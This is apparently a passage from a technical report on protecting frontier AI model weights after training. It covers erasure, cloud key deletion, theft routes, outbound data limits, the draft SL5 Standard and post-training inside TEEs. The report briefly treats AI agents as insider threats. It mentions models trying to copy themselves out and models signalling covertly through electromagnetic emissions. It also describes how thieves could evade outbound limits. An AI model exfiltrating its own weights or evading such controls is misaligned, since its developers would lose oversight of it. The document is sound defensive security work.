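Physical destruction works on drives that are too damaged to accept an erase command. Chandramouli and Hibbard list disintegrating, incinerating, melting, pulverising and shredding, but advise against pulverising or shredding drives that hold anything but the least sensitive data. Drives now store data so densely that a small fragment can contain a lot of it. Bending a drive or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read.

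Degaussing, which erases magnetic drives with a strong magnetic field, doesn't work on flash because flash doesn't store data magnetically. Wei and colleagues degaussed seven flash chips with a machine that could thoroughly erase modern hard drives, and all the data survived. Older degaussers can also fail to erase newer magnetic drives.

The drives cost little compared with training a frontier model. The ten checkpoints would fill about ten 15 TB drives, or thirty if the system kept three replicas. Finding the right drives is harder, because a large storage system may spread each file over hundreds of them, mixed with other people's data. A cloud customer usually can't ask for those drives to be melted.

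### CPU and GPU memory

Ordinary CPU and GPU memory loses its contents without power, so Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest that most organisations concentrate on drives. For weights, memory needs attention too, because a training program may leave the contents of its buffers in memory when it ends. Releasing memory makes it available to other programs but doesn't necessarily erase it.

The simplest method is to end every program that has the weights, then cut the power to the machine. A restart from the operating system may not be enough, since the memory can stay powered during the restart. Even cutting the power doesn't clear memory instantly. Wei and colleagues cite "cold boot" attacks, which recovered data from memory chips after the power was off. The owner should therefore leave the machine off, under guard, for a while before anyone opens it.

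If the owner erases the drives while the training program is still running, the program might save another checkpoint. If the owner cuts the power first, the owner may have to restart the machine to issue the erase commands, which is fine as long as the training program doesn't restart too. Cutting the power also removes storage keys from memory, so cryptographic erasure isn't complete until every machine that had those keys has been powered off.

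On rented machines, the owner of the weights can stop its own programs but usually can't cut the power, so it has to rely on the provider to clear the memory before another customer uses the machine.

### How long deletion takes in the cloud

Cloud providers delay the deletion of keys because a customer who deletes the wrong key loses everything that key protects. As of 2025, AWS made customers wait between 7 and 30 days, with 30 as the default. Microsoft kept deleted keys recoverable for 7 to 90 days. Data can take longer to disappear, and Google's published policy allowed about six months for deleted data to leave its backups.

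The following timeline for the 1-trillion-parameter model uses those periods. The times for the owner's own steps are assumptions.

| Time since the finished file was saved | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisioning window opens, and the owner stops all writes |
| 1 hour | The owner has hashed and encrypted the 2 TB file |
| 3 hours | A TEE has decrypted the file, matched the hash and run the test prompts |
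| Day 1 | The share-holders restore the key in a second TEE |
| Day 2 | The owner deletes the files, erases local drives, switches off the machines and schedules deletion of the storage key |
| Day 9 | The KMS deletes the storage key, if the owner chose a 7-day wait |
| Day 32 | The KMS deletes the storage key, if the owner kept a 30-day wait |
| About day 180 | Data that depended on the provider's ordinary deletion has left its backups |

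The owner's steps take two days, but the window could last six months. Its length depends mostly on how the owner set up the storage before training. If the storage key is in the provider's KMS, the window lasts until day 9 or day 32. If the owner runs its own KMS and can destroy every copy of the key at once, the window can end on day 2. AWS also lets customers import their own key material and delete it without the waiting period, but the owner must then also destroy its original copy.

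During the waiting period, AWS blocks use of the key, so someone who copies the ciphertext can't decrypt it straight away. But an administrator, or an attacker with that administrator's account, can cancel the deletion and make the key usable again. The owner should require several people to approve a cancellation, as it does for a change to the key-release policy.

The owner can also shorten the window by doing some of the work before training ends. The data key doesn't depend on the weights, so the owner can generate it, split the recovery key and test the recovery in advance. It can also rehearse the whole procedure on an older model. Only the steps that need the finished weights have to happen after the last save. Preparing this way could cut the owner's part from two days to several hours.

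### Proofs of erasure

Erasure is hard to prove because the evidence has to show that something no longer exists. For a single device, however, there is an elegant method. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), designed it for small devices such as industrial sensors, which might contain malicious code:

1. A trusted computer, the verifier, generates as many random bits as the device can store.
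2. The device writes them to its memory, filling all of it.
3. The device sends the bits back, and the verifier compares them with the originals.

Random data can't be compressed, so a memory filled with it has no room for anything else. To keep a 256-bit key, a device would have to discard 256 of the random bits and then guess them when the verifier asks for them back. Its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 2^256, regardless of its computing power.

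Sending everything in both directions is slow but possible. Filling 140 TB of storage at 10 GB per second would take about 3.9 hours, and reading it all back would take as long again. To save time, Perito and Tsudik also considered having the device return a short value computed from its memory, but this gives up the unconditional guarantee.

The assumptions are a bigger obstacle. Perito and Tsudik assume that:

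- the verifier knows the exact size of the device's memory;
- nobody has modified the hardware;
- the device has a small read-only program that receives and returns the bits;
- the device gets no help from anyone else during the test.

The assumption about size fails for SSDs. Those that Wei and colleagues tested had 6% to 25% more flash than their advertised capacity. At those rates, 140 TB of drives would have 8 to 35 TB of hidden space, enough for 4 to 17 copies of the 2 TB file. The device could return every random bit correctly and still hold the whole model. To prove erasure, the verifier would also need a way to fill the hidden space.

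In a datacentre, it is hard to rule out that a server is storing the random bits on another machine. It could send them over a fast network and fetch them back when asked for them. Later protocols time the replies, because fetching the bits from a distant machine would take too long. But a signal can travel to a machine 150 metres away and back in a microsecond, and the other machine might be in the next rack. Disconnecting the server from the network before the test would be more reliable.

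The method is most useful when a machine changes hands. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* makes this point about small connected devices, where erasure protects the previous owner's data and assures the new owner that no malicious software remains. An AI developer returning a rented server has a similar interest in protecting its weights. But even a perfect proof of erasure would cover only that server, and someone could already have copied the weights to another machine.

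### Logs, witnesses and audits

For everything beyond a single device, the owner has to rely on records and people. A log can record that a particular account issued an erase command at a particular time and that the drive reported success, but that report can be false, as it was for the drive that kept all its data.

Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each erased drive. It records the drive's manufacturer, model and serial number, the erasure method and tool, the verification method, and the names and signatures of the people responsible. They warn that if an organisation tracks its drives only when it erases them, the certificates show which drives it erased but not whether it missed any. Tracking therefore has to start when a drive enters the building.

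Witnesses can confirm that nobody swapped a drive on the way to the furnace. Their confirmation is most useful when they come from a different team or company than the people doing the work. But they can't tell what was on the drive, and they can't account for drives that nobody brought to them.

An audit is the only one of these that can look for copies missing from the inventory. An auditor might compare the inventory with the storage system's records. If storage use grew by 500 TB during training and the inventory accounts for only 470 TB, the remaining 30 TB could hold two full checkpoints. The auditor could also check network records for large transfers and try to recover data from a few erased drives. A clean audit makes a surviving copy less likely, but it could still miss a researcher's copy on a disconnected drive.

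A TEE could provide stronger evidence that a key is gone. If an audited program generates the key inside the TEE and has no function for exporting it, the attestation shows that no copy should exist outside. Once the program erases the key, or the TEE shuts down without saving it, nobody can decrypt the data. This approach doesn't work for weights that ordinary training machines have to read, because those machines need the key in their own memory, where an administrator could copy it.

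### Reasons to keep a copy

An owner has several reasons to hesitate before destroying weights that cost a great deal to produce. A backup protects against accidents. Researchers may want to study an old model years later, or compare it with a new one. A lawsuit can oblige a company to preserve evidence, which might include checkpoints as well as the finished model. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise organisations to consult the people responsible for records and privacy before erasing anything.

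Some developers have also promised to keep their models. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it could make old models available again.

None of these reasons requires an unencrypted copy. The owner can indefinitely keep encrypted copies of the finished model and, if it might want to continue training, the last full checkpoint. For the example model, the two total 16 TB. The owner can therefore destroy every unencrypted copy and still keep a promise to preserve the model's weights. Under a legal hold, the owner would still have to be able to produce the material if a court asks for it, and destroying a key could count as destroying evidence.

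Long-term preservation makes key management harder. The key has to survive staff changes, hardware failures and perhaps the end of the KMS product that holds it. The approved TEE may also become obsolete, so after ten years the owner might have a valid key but a policy that releases it only to a processor nobody makes any more. To avoid this, the owner has to move the key to a newer TEE while the old one still works, and test from time to time that the preserved model still runs.

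Keeping plaintext copies from reappearing is harder when a model is used for research or further training than when it is only stored. If a team decrypts the model on ordinary machines a year later to fine-tune it, the plaintext weights are back in memory, and every checkpoint adds another 14 TB of plaintext. This reopens the provisioning window, so the owner has to repeat the whole procedure. The alternative is to do the work inside a TEE.

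No major AI developer appears to have said publicly that it destroys its unencrypted copies after provisioning a model. The white paper's recommendation doesn't show that Anthropic follows it. Developers rarely publish this kind of operational detail, so their silence isn't good evidence that they keep the copies.

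## What can go wrong before the last unencrypted copy is destroyed

A thief needs only one plaintext copy and can take it at any time during the provisioning window. Destroying the copies sooner reduces the risk less than one might expect, because an intruder already inside the developer's network may need only a few hours. The owner therefore also has to control who can reach the weights and how fast data can leave.

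### When the window opens and closes

The finished weights are exposed from the moment a program produces them in the memory of an ordinary machine, perhaps some minutes before it saves them. Checkpoints from shortly before then are also worth stealing, so the controls need to be in place before the last stage of training begins.

The window closes when nobody can recover the last unencrypted copy. In cloud storage, files can remain recoverable for months after the owner deletes them. A log shows the owner when the window opened, but the owner can only estimate when it closed, because a copy missing from the inventory may still be recoverable.

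### How the weights can leave

#### A compromised training or conversion server

The machines that train, merge, quantise and encrypt a model must read it in plaintext, so an attacker who gains administrator rights on any of them can read it too. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

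The owner can reduce this risk by setting aside a few machines for merging, quantising and encrypting, installing no other software on them and connecting them only to the storage that holds the weights. At SL3, RAND asks for both dedicated devices for weights and frequent checks of each system against a clean reference configuration.

This control doesn't cover the training cluster, which is too large and changes too often for the owner to lock down in the same way. An intruder there can take the weights before they reach the conversion machine. The conversion machine also has to open files from the cluster, and some checkpoint formats can contain code that runs when a program loads them. The reference configuration may also be unsafe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that, on machines that build TEE programs, malware may already be present when somebody makes the template.

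#### Stolen credentials

An attacker with a stolen password or access token can copy the weights through the ordinary storage interface, without exploiting any software flaw. Such tokens are easy to leak. RAND cites a scan of PyPI, the public library of Python packages, that found 57 working keys to Amazon cloud accounts.

The main control is to require a second person's approval before anyone can read or copy the weights. A thief then has to compromise two people, or trick one of them into approving the request. Hardware security keys also help, because a thief can't use a stolen password without the physical key.

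Two-person approval doesn't cover automated requests. A training job may read checkpoints thousands of times under its own account, too often for people to approve each read. If an attacker steals that account's token, the attacker's requests look like normal training. The owner can limit the damage by letting the account read only the current run's files, and only from the machines assigned to that run.

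#### An insider

A spy may be an employee who already has permission to use the weights. RAND's examples from espionage include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade. RAND also warns that capable governments train people before they apply for sensitive jobs. Many organisations select candidates by similar criteria, so one trained recruit could suit several AI companies.

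The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. A narrow interface, such as a server that limits its output, eases this conflict by letting many people use the weights while very few can copy them.

The few people who remain are hard to control because somebody has to maintain the interface, repair the storage and replace failed drives. Two-person approval helps here too, unless both people are involved in the theft. Thiergart and colleagues repeat government advice to rotate the people who share this duty, which makes it harder for two of them to plan a theft together.

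An AI agent that can start jobs on the research cluster is also an insider, since it has credentials and can copy files. Thiergart and colleagues count models that try to copy themselves out as insider threats, but the first version of their standard has no measures specific to such models.

#### A tampered encryption tool

The encryption tool reads the entire model and handles the data key. A malicious version can leak the 32-byte key instead of the 2 TB of weights, and no practical limit on outbound data would prevent that. It can also choose a key that the attacker can predict. In either case, the attacker can then steal the ciphertext from less protected storage and decrypt it.

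Predictable keys have a precedent in Dual_EC_DRBG, a standardised random-number generator that many cryptographers believe was designed to let its creators predict its output. RAND cites work on it among its examples of deliberate back doors.

Reproducible builds and code review are the usual controls, as they are for the program in the TEE. Testing the encrypted file cannot show whether the key leaked, because the file decrypts correctly either way. Reproducible builds also do not detect flaws already in the reviewed source.

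Thiergart and colleagues require data on network links between facilities to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. An owner could apply a similar rule to the model by encrypting the file with one tool, then encrypting the result with an unrelated tool on another machine, using another key. Someone who obtained only one key could not decrypt the model. The first tool could still send out the plaintext itself, but the file is large, so a limit on outbound traffic can slow the transfer. Each server would have to decrypt the file a second time whenever it loads the model, which would probably take a few minutes.

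#### A forgotten export

A researcher who exports a checkpoint for an experiment and forgets about it leaves a copy that no one is guarding. According to a news report that RAND cites, Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data in 2023. That much data could include 19 copies of the 2 TB example model.

The control is to keep a few copies in central storage and search the network for others. The owner can't count on finding every export, so it helps if exports are already unreadable. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends protecting weights cryptographically while a developer is generating them, as well as in storage. If the training software encrypts every checkpoint as it saves it, a file that someone copies to the wrong place is only ciphertext. Encryption gives less protection to the working copies that researchers make deliberately, because they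 usually export a checkpoint to use it and have to decrypt it first.

### A simple model of the risk

A short calculation shows how the number of copies and the length of the window combine. Suppose that each copy has a small, constant chance *h* of being stolen in any hour. This rate is called the hazard. The chance that one copy survives *t* hours is then about exp(−*ht*). If thefts of different copies are independent, the chance that all the copies survive is the product of these terms, so the exponents add up:

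*P*(theft) = 1 − exp(−Σ *ht*), with the sum taken over all copies

If there are 20 copies, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being stolen in any hour, each copy would last about 114 years on average before somebody stole it.

| Length of window | Copy-hours | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 480 | 0.05% |
| 9 days | 4,320 | 0.43% |
| 30 days | 14,400 | 1.4% |
| 180 days | 86,400 | 8.3% |

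The hazard is illustrative, and nobody has published a measured value. With a hazard ten times higher, the 30-day figure would be 13%, and with one ten times lower it would be 0.14%. RAND's scores can't be used to estimate the hazard, because RAND rates how likely a single operation is to succeed, from 1 to 5, but not how often anyone tries. Counting known thefts would give too low a figure because, as RAND points out, the public learns of only some attacks.

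The formula is still useful for comparing copies. Suppose the owner destroys 18 of the 20 copies after one day, but the other two survive in backups for 180 days. The total is 9,072 copy-hours, and the two backups account for 95% of it. Finding and destroying those two backups early would reduce the risk far more than destroying the other 18 copies a few hours sooner.

### Where the model fails

#### Copies share administrators

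The formula treats each copy as a separate target, but one administrator's account may give access to all 20. In that case, destroying 19 copies does little to stop an attacker who has taken over that account.

Suppose half of the total hazard in the example comes from such shared weaknesses and stays the same however many copies there are. If the owner keeps one copy instead of 20 for 30 days, the chance of theft under the original formula falls from 1.4% to 0.07%. With the shared hazard included, it falls only to about 0.75%. To reduce the shared part, the owner has to give the copies separate administrators or protect the administrators' accounts better.

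#### The intruder may already be inside

A constant hazard also implies that an attack is equally likely to begin at any hour. A well-prepared attacker might instead break in months before the model is finished and wait. RAND says that most advanced persistent threats, a category that includes state hacking groups, go undiscovered for years. An attacker already in the network when the window opens may need only hours to find and copy the file.

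Suppose there is a 1% chance that such an intruder is present and will succeed within a day. This raises the risk in the original example from 1.4% to 2.4% for a 30-day window, and from 0.05% to 1.05% for a one-day window. Shortening the window from 30 days to one now reduces the risk by a little more than half, rather than the thirtyfold reduction calculated with the simple formula.

Hurrying can also increase the risk. An engineer who has to convert, encrypt, test and erase everything in a day may skip a check, or give a colleague temporary access and forget to revoke it. Rehearsing the procedure is safer than setting a tight deadline for the first attempt.

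### What a limit on outbound data buys

A short window would protect the weights much better if copying them took longer than the window lasted. The owner can arrange this by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy the weights at different rates, for the 2 TB file and for a version rounded to four bits per weight.

| Outbound rate | 2 TB at 16 bits | 0.5 TB at 4 bits |
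|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 19 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 6 months | 46 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 5 years | 15 months |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection. At 1 Gbit/s, even a one-day window is ample time to copy the full file. At 10 Mbit/s, the thief could copy only 108 GB in a day, about a fifth of the four-bit version.

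The limit also gives the security team time to react. If the team needs three days to notice and stop a suspicious transfer, the limit has to be below about 15 Mbit/s to keep the four-bit version from being fully copied out before then. It has to apply to the machines' combined traffic, because 100 machines limited to 10 Mbit/s each can together send 1 Gbit/s.

An intruder can get around a low limit on outbound data by copying the weights to an obscure directory on another machine, at the full speed of the internal network, and then sending them out slowly over several months. The hidden copy survives when the owner destroys every copy in the inventory. The owner therefore has to keep the limit in force after destroying those copies, and has to monitor internal transfers too. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

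The owner has to send 2 TB of ciphertext to the machines that will run the model, which would take 19 days at an outbound limit of 10 Mbit/s. If the owner lifts the limit for a few hours, a thief can also send the weights out during that time, and a network device can't distinguish a model encrypted with the owner's key from one encrypted with the thief's. It is safer to carry the ciphertext out on a physical drive, after two people have checked that its hash matches that of the file they meant to send.

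RAND reports "heated debate" among its experts about output limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to it. Who is right probably depends partly on what the machine does. A machine that only converts and encrypts models has almost nothing else to send, so a strict limit would barely interfere with its work. A server that answers millions of customers is much harder to limit.

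### Why the window keeps reopening

Each new model starts another window in which plaintext copies exist. Anthropic released models on 9 June, 24 July, 1 September and 22 September 2026, on average 35 days apart. If a developer on that schedule took 30 days to destroy each model's plaintext copies, it would have at least one window open on 81 of the 105 days between the first release and the last, assuming it finished each model the same number of days before its release. If it took two days, the total would be six days.

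At the same pace, a developer would release about ten models a year. With 20 copies of each model and the illustrative hazard, the yearly chance of theft would be about 14% with 30-day windows and 0.5% with one-day windows.

These figures count only finished models. A developer that trains continuously nearly always has its next model in plaintext too, at some stage of completion. Storing ten checkpoints of that model for a year adds 87,600 copy-hours, which alone carry an 8.4% chance of theft. When these checkpoints are included, shortening the windows from 30 days to one reduces the yearly risk from about 21% to about 9%. Most of the remaining risk comes from checkpoints that the developer still needs.

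Some of these thefts would be less serious than others, because an early checkpoint is a weaker model. If a developer like this destroys unencrypted copies promptly, fewer old models can be stolen, but the current model's security still depends on how well the developer protects its training machines.

### The SL5 Standard's rules for places that hold weights

The draft SL5 Standard (Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026) is about protecting those machines. It assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main use case is a developer that is close to automating AI research and whose models are worth more for internal use than as a product. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

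#### Weight Enclaves

All work on the protected models takes place on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, Thiergart and colleagues put the systems that directly read the weights inside "Weight Enclaves". A Weight Enclave is an isolated group of machines for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research, and despite its name it isn't a TEE. Merging, quantising and encrypting a model also require direct access to the weights, so an owner would have to do them in a Weight Enclave too.

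Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in a Weight Enclave. Interactive coding is forbidden there, so researchers can't explore the weights as they go. They can work more freely in the rest of the network, which also runs AI-written experiments in confined environments.

Hardware must cap the rate at which data leaves a Weight Enclave, so that stealing the weights would take an attacker unacceptably long even if nobody noticed. Thiergart and colleagues list how low the cap should be as an open question. They suggest ways to work within a low cap, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from the answers it sends out. A powerful model could also send out only the plan for an experiment and leave a less capable model outside to carry it out. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output the developer needs.

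Each Weight Enclave must be in one building complex or site, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Anything too large for the cap must be moved on encrypted physical media. This is a minor inconvenience for a 2 TB model, but a serious problem for a developer that trains one model across several sites, because those sites normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be impossible under this rule, and mention carrying updates between sites once a day as a speculative alternative.

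The Weight Enclave proposal requires physical as well as logical separation, but how much is undecided. An enclave might need its own rack, room or building. These options differ greatly in cost and in who could reach the machines.

#### The buildings

The whole network has to be inside "Red Zones", which follow the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive information:

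- Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety rules require them.
- People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind someone else.
- At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Visitors, including equipment suppliers, need a constant escort.
- Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden.
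- Shielding blocks radio signals from the equipment, since an attacker may be able to reconstruct data from them.

Racks in a Weight Enclave need their own shielding, which must weaken signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues call for this because states can extract information from such signals and an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying them. It is also undecided whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

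#### The people

Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one must belong to the most thoroughly vetted of five staff groups. The approval system should enforce this technically, for instance by giving each person only part of a key. The developer repeats background checks on the most thoroughly vetted group every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company's checks are good enough against the attackers they have in mind, and say government help may be necessary.

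They also let the company's own security chief certify its buildings, and ask whether self-certification is worth much. An independent inspection would give outsiders better evidence that the owner's weights are safe.

#### What the draft leaves to the owner

These rules would make most of the thefts described above harder. A stolen password would be useless from outside the network, and a copy would be very unlikely to end up forgotten on a laptop. The people who test and sign the encryption tool could still miss a back door planted in it. An owner who sells access to the model over the internet would have to deliver a copy to machines outside this network, and that copy would still need encryption and attested key release.

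The draft has no controls on erasing storage, so an owner could follow all of it and still leave hundreds of plaintext checkpoints in a Weight Enclave. The checkpoints would be much harder to steal there, but anyone who broke in would find all of them.

### What developers say about their own controls

The Institute for Security and Technology, which runs the task force behind the standard, says that current best practices at frontier AI developers fall short of SL5. Without a change of course, it expects them to still fall short when AI research becomes largely automated. The institute is campaigning for more security, but RAND reached a similar view of SL5 in 2024.

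When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules in May 2025, it reported more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They include two-person approval for access to weights, closer review of changes to its systems, and software that lets only approved programs run on employees' computers.

Anthropic had also introduced what it called "preliminary" limits on outbound data, which let its systems block a transfer if an unusual amount of data starts to leave. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. Setting the limits also helped the company because it first had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why. It said that defences against more sophisticated insiders needed further work.

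This is the company's own account, and it is more than a year old. The announcement doesn't give the rate limit or the number of plaintext copies, so an outsider can't use it to work out how long a theft would take. Thiergart and colleagues thank security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI among their contributors, but this doesn't mean that those people endorse the standard or that either company has committed to following it.

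## Finishing the weights inside a TEE

If an owner finishes its model inside a TEE, no plaintext copy of the finished weights exists outside, so the owner has none to destroy. However, the TEE protects only what the steps inside it add. If the model that went in also exists in plaintext on the training cluster, a thief can take that model and repeat the remaining steps. The protection therefore depends on how early in training the owner moves the work inside.

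### How early the work moves inside

| Steps inside TEEs | What never exists in plaintext outside | What a thief may find outside | What the thief has to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training | Any version of the model | No weights | Everything |
| Post-training and later steps | The post-trained model | The base model and its checkpoints | Post-training |
| Merging or quantisation only | The file the owner deploys | The post-trained model | A conversion, perhaps a few hours' work |

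Moving only the last conversion inside the TEE achieves very little. The 16-bit model left outside is probably slightly better than the quantised one the owner deploys, and a thief with enough GPUs can run it or quantise it with public tools. Merging is no harder to repeat for a thief who has the source models and can guess their proportions. The owner still has to destroy all of those inputs.

If post-training happens inside the TEE, a thief who steals the base model still has to post-train it. A thief with Ling-1T's base model, for example, would have to more than double its score on olympiad problems to match the finished model. That takes computing power, skilled people, training examples, and practice tasks with a way to grade them. The owner has to keep its post-training data as secret as the weights, because a thief with both the data and the base model can repeat the post-training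 and get a comparable model. But a thief who wants the model for something dangerous may prefer the base version, which has had little or no training to refuse requests.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that post-training needs the same level of protection as inference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of models that need SL4 or above may want to hide the weights even from themselves, starting with pretraining. The only way to do that is to train the whole model in TEEs, which requires far more protected hardware than any other option.

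An owner can also combine the two remedies by pre-training the model on a hardened cluster, encrypting the base model for a TEE, destroying the plaintext copies and doing all post-training inside the TEE. The base model would still be exposed for a while, but the finished weights would have no provisioning window.

### A post-training run, step by step

Suppose the owner of the 1-trillion-parameter model has encrypted its base model and wants to post-train it on rented machines. No published procedure covers the whole run, but the methods for delivering weights can be extended to it:

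1. The owner approves a training program. Its measurement covers the code and the settings that determine what may leave the TEEs.
2. Each machine starts the program in a TEE, and one machine acts as coordinator. The coordinator checks the attestations of all the other CPUs and GPUs, and the other machines check the coordinator's. It rejects any machine in debug mode, since one readable machine could expose its share of the model.
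3. The TEEs exchange keys. Each attestation contains a temporary public key, and the machines use these to set up encrypted connections with one another.
4. The KMS releases the keys for the base model and the training data. The machines read both from ordinary storage and decrypt them inside.
5. The machines train the model and exchange gradients and intermediate results over the encrypted connections.
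6. At each save, the TEEs encrypt the checkpoint with a key they generated themselves and write the ciphertext to ordinary storage.
7. The TEEs test the model and release only its scores.
8. The TEEs encrypt the finished weights with a new data key and sign a manifest of the hashes. One of them checks the attestation of the TEE that will run the model, then sends it the data key, encrypted with that TEE's public key. The ciphertext travels through ordinary storage, and nobody decrypts it until the inference TEE loads the model.

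The gradients in step 5 need as much protection as the weights. In the simplest form of training, each step subtracts the gradient *g*, multiplied by the learning rate *η*, from the weights. After *T* steps the weights are

*W*(*T*) = *W*(0) − *η*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₜ), where the last term is the gradient of step *T*.

Someone who has the base model *W*(0) and records every gradient can compute the finished model without breaking into any TEE. Adam's formula is more complicated, but it also computes each update from the gradients. An owner that encrypts its checkpoints but leaves the network between machines unencrypted would therefore leak the model to anyone who can record the traffic.

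Hardware failures make steps 2 and 3 routine. Meta's 419 interruptions in 54 days come to almost eight a day, so replacement machines have to pass attestation and receive keys automatically. Several TEEs also need to hold the checkpoint key, or one broken machine could make every checkpoint unreadable. When training resumes, the host might supply an old checkpoint, perhaps one from before the model's safety training. The TEEs can detect this if each checkpoint includes its step number and they record the latest number where the host cannot change it.

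Changing the code during a run, as engineers often do to fix bugs or adjust settings, is more awkward. Each new version of the program has a different measurement, so it cannot open the old version's checkpoints until somebody approves it. With the 24-hour delay that RAND asks for at SL4, the cluster could be idle for a day after every fix. A possible solution is to split the program. A small outer part, which rarely changes, would hold the keys and control everything that leaves the TEE. The training code would run in a sandbox inside the outer part, and engineers could change it more freely because it could send data out only through the outer part. The security of the weights would then depend on the sandbox and on how much the outer part lets through.

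### Quantising a model in a TEE with PREPARE

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, published an algorithm for one of these steps. They wanted auditors to be able to test a model without seeing its weights. Some TEEs are too small for a full model, so their PREPARE algorithm makes a quantised version and proves which model it came from:

1. A TEE generates a public key *pk* and a private key *sk*, and publishes an attestation that contains *pk*.
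2. The developer checks the attestation. It then uses *pk* to create a random symmetric key *k* and a short ciphertext *c*, from which only the holder of *sk* can recover *k*.
3. The developer encrypts its model *M* with *k* and sends the result to the TEE together with *c*.
4. The TEE recovers *k*, decrypts *M* and quantises it to get *M_q*.
5. The TEE computes the hashes of *M* and *M_q*, and the hardware signs an attestation that contains both.
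6. The TEE encrypts *M_q*, sends it back to the developer, publishes the attestation and shuts down.

The attestation in step 5 links the two hashes. Anyone who has checked the TEE's program can conclude, without seeing either model, that the model with one hash is a quantised version of the model with the other. An owner could also use such attestations in finalisation. If every step from the base model to the deployed file produced one, the inference TEE could reject any file that did not come from the approved run.

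#### Which key encrypts the result

Step 6 of the printed algorithm appears to contain a mistake. It uses *c* as the encryption key, but *c* is the short ciphertext that the developer sent over the network in step 3, so anyone who recorded that message could decrypt the quantised model. In the paper's text, Schnabl and colleagues say that the TEE uses "the same symmetric key *k*", which only the developer and the TEE have. This must be what they meant, so an implementation should follow the text instead of the listing.

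The prototype uses AES-GCM, so using *k* in both directions is safe only if the two sides never use the same nonce. Their nonces would overlap if both numbered their chunks from zero. Deriving a separate key for each direction makes such overlap safe. Schnabl and colleagues say their listings leave out details a real system needs, such as replay prevention and key rotation.

#### What PREPARE leaves with the developer

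The algorithm is not designed to remove the developer's plaintext copy. The developer starts with *M* and still has it at the end, and it can decrypt *M_q* because it knows *k*. To use PREPARE for finalisation, an owner would have to change both the input and the output. *M* would have to come from another TEE, encrypted under a key that no person knows, and *M_q* would have to leave encrypted under a data key that only the inference TEE can obtain.

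Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which provide CPUs but no GPU. The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 4 bits and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU. That is far too slow for a commercial service, but converting a model takes much less arithmetic than serving it. Simple rounding and checkpoint averaging can both be done one layer at a time, so the TEE does not need enough memory for the whole model. At an assumed 10 GB per second, a TEE could read the 64 TB of checkpoints behind Ling-1T's base model in a little under two hours. Conversion inside a TEE therefore looks practical even for very large models, although it protects less than the other ways of finishing the weights there.

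### Training on up to eight GPUs

Companies already fine-tune models in TEEs on a single machine. The start-up Workshop Labs is building Silo, a private system for post-training and inference, on TEEs rented from Tinfoil. According to Tinfoil (2026), customers send encrypted training data into the TEE, the model is fine-tuned there, and the resulting weights never leave the TEE. Even Workshop Labs is not supposed to be able to read them. Tinfoil offers up to eight H200 or B200 GPUs per container.

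Silo fine-tunes openly published models, so anyone can download the starting weights. The TEE protects the customer's data and whatever the fine-tuning adds, which is what these customers want to hide. A developer of a secret model would also need to protect the base model, which is itself worth stealing.

#### Measured slowdowns

Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured training performance with protection on and off. They work for Tinfoil, so they have an interest in the result, but they published figures worse than those NVIDIA advertises. The last column of the table is calculated from their throughput figures.

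| Model | GPUs | What the training changes | Throughput lost | Time for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200 | A small adapter | 32.3% | 1.48 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200 | All weights | 18.0% | 1.22 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300 | A small adapter | 29.7% | 1.42 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300 | All weights | 21.0% | 1.27 times |

In protected mode, the GPUs do arithmetic at almost full speed, and the slowdown comes from communication. The GPU on an ordinary server reads the CPU's memory directly, but here the data is encrypted and has to go through a shared staging area, as do commands from the CPU to the GPU. On the B300, issuing one command took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4, and a training step can involve thousands of commands. Adapter training slows down more because it does less arithmetic per step but needs nearly as many commands.

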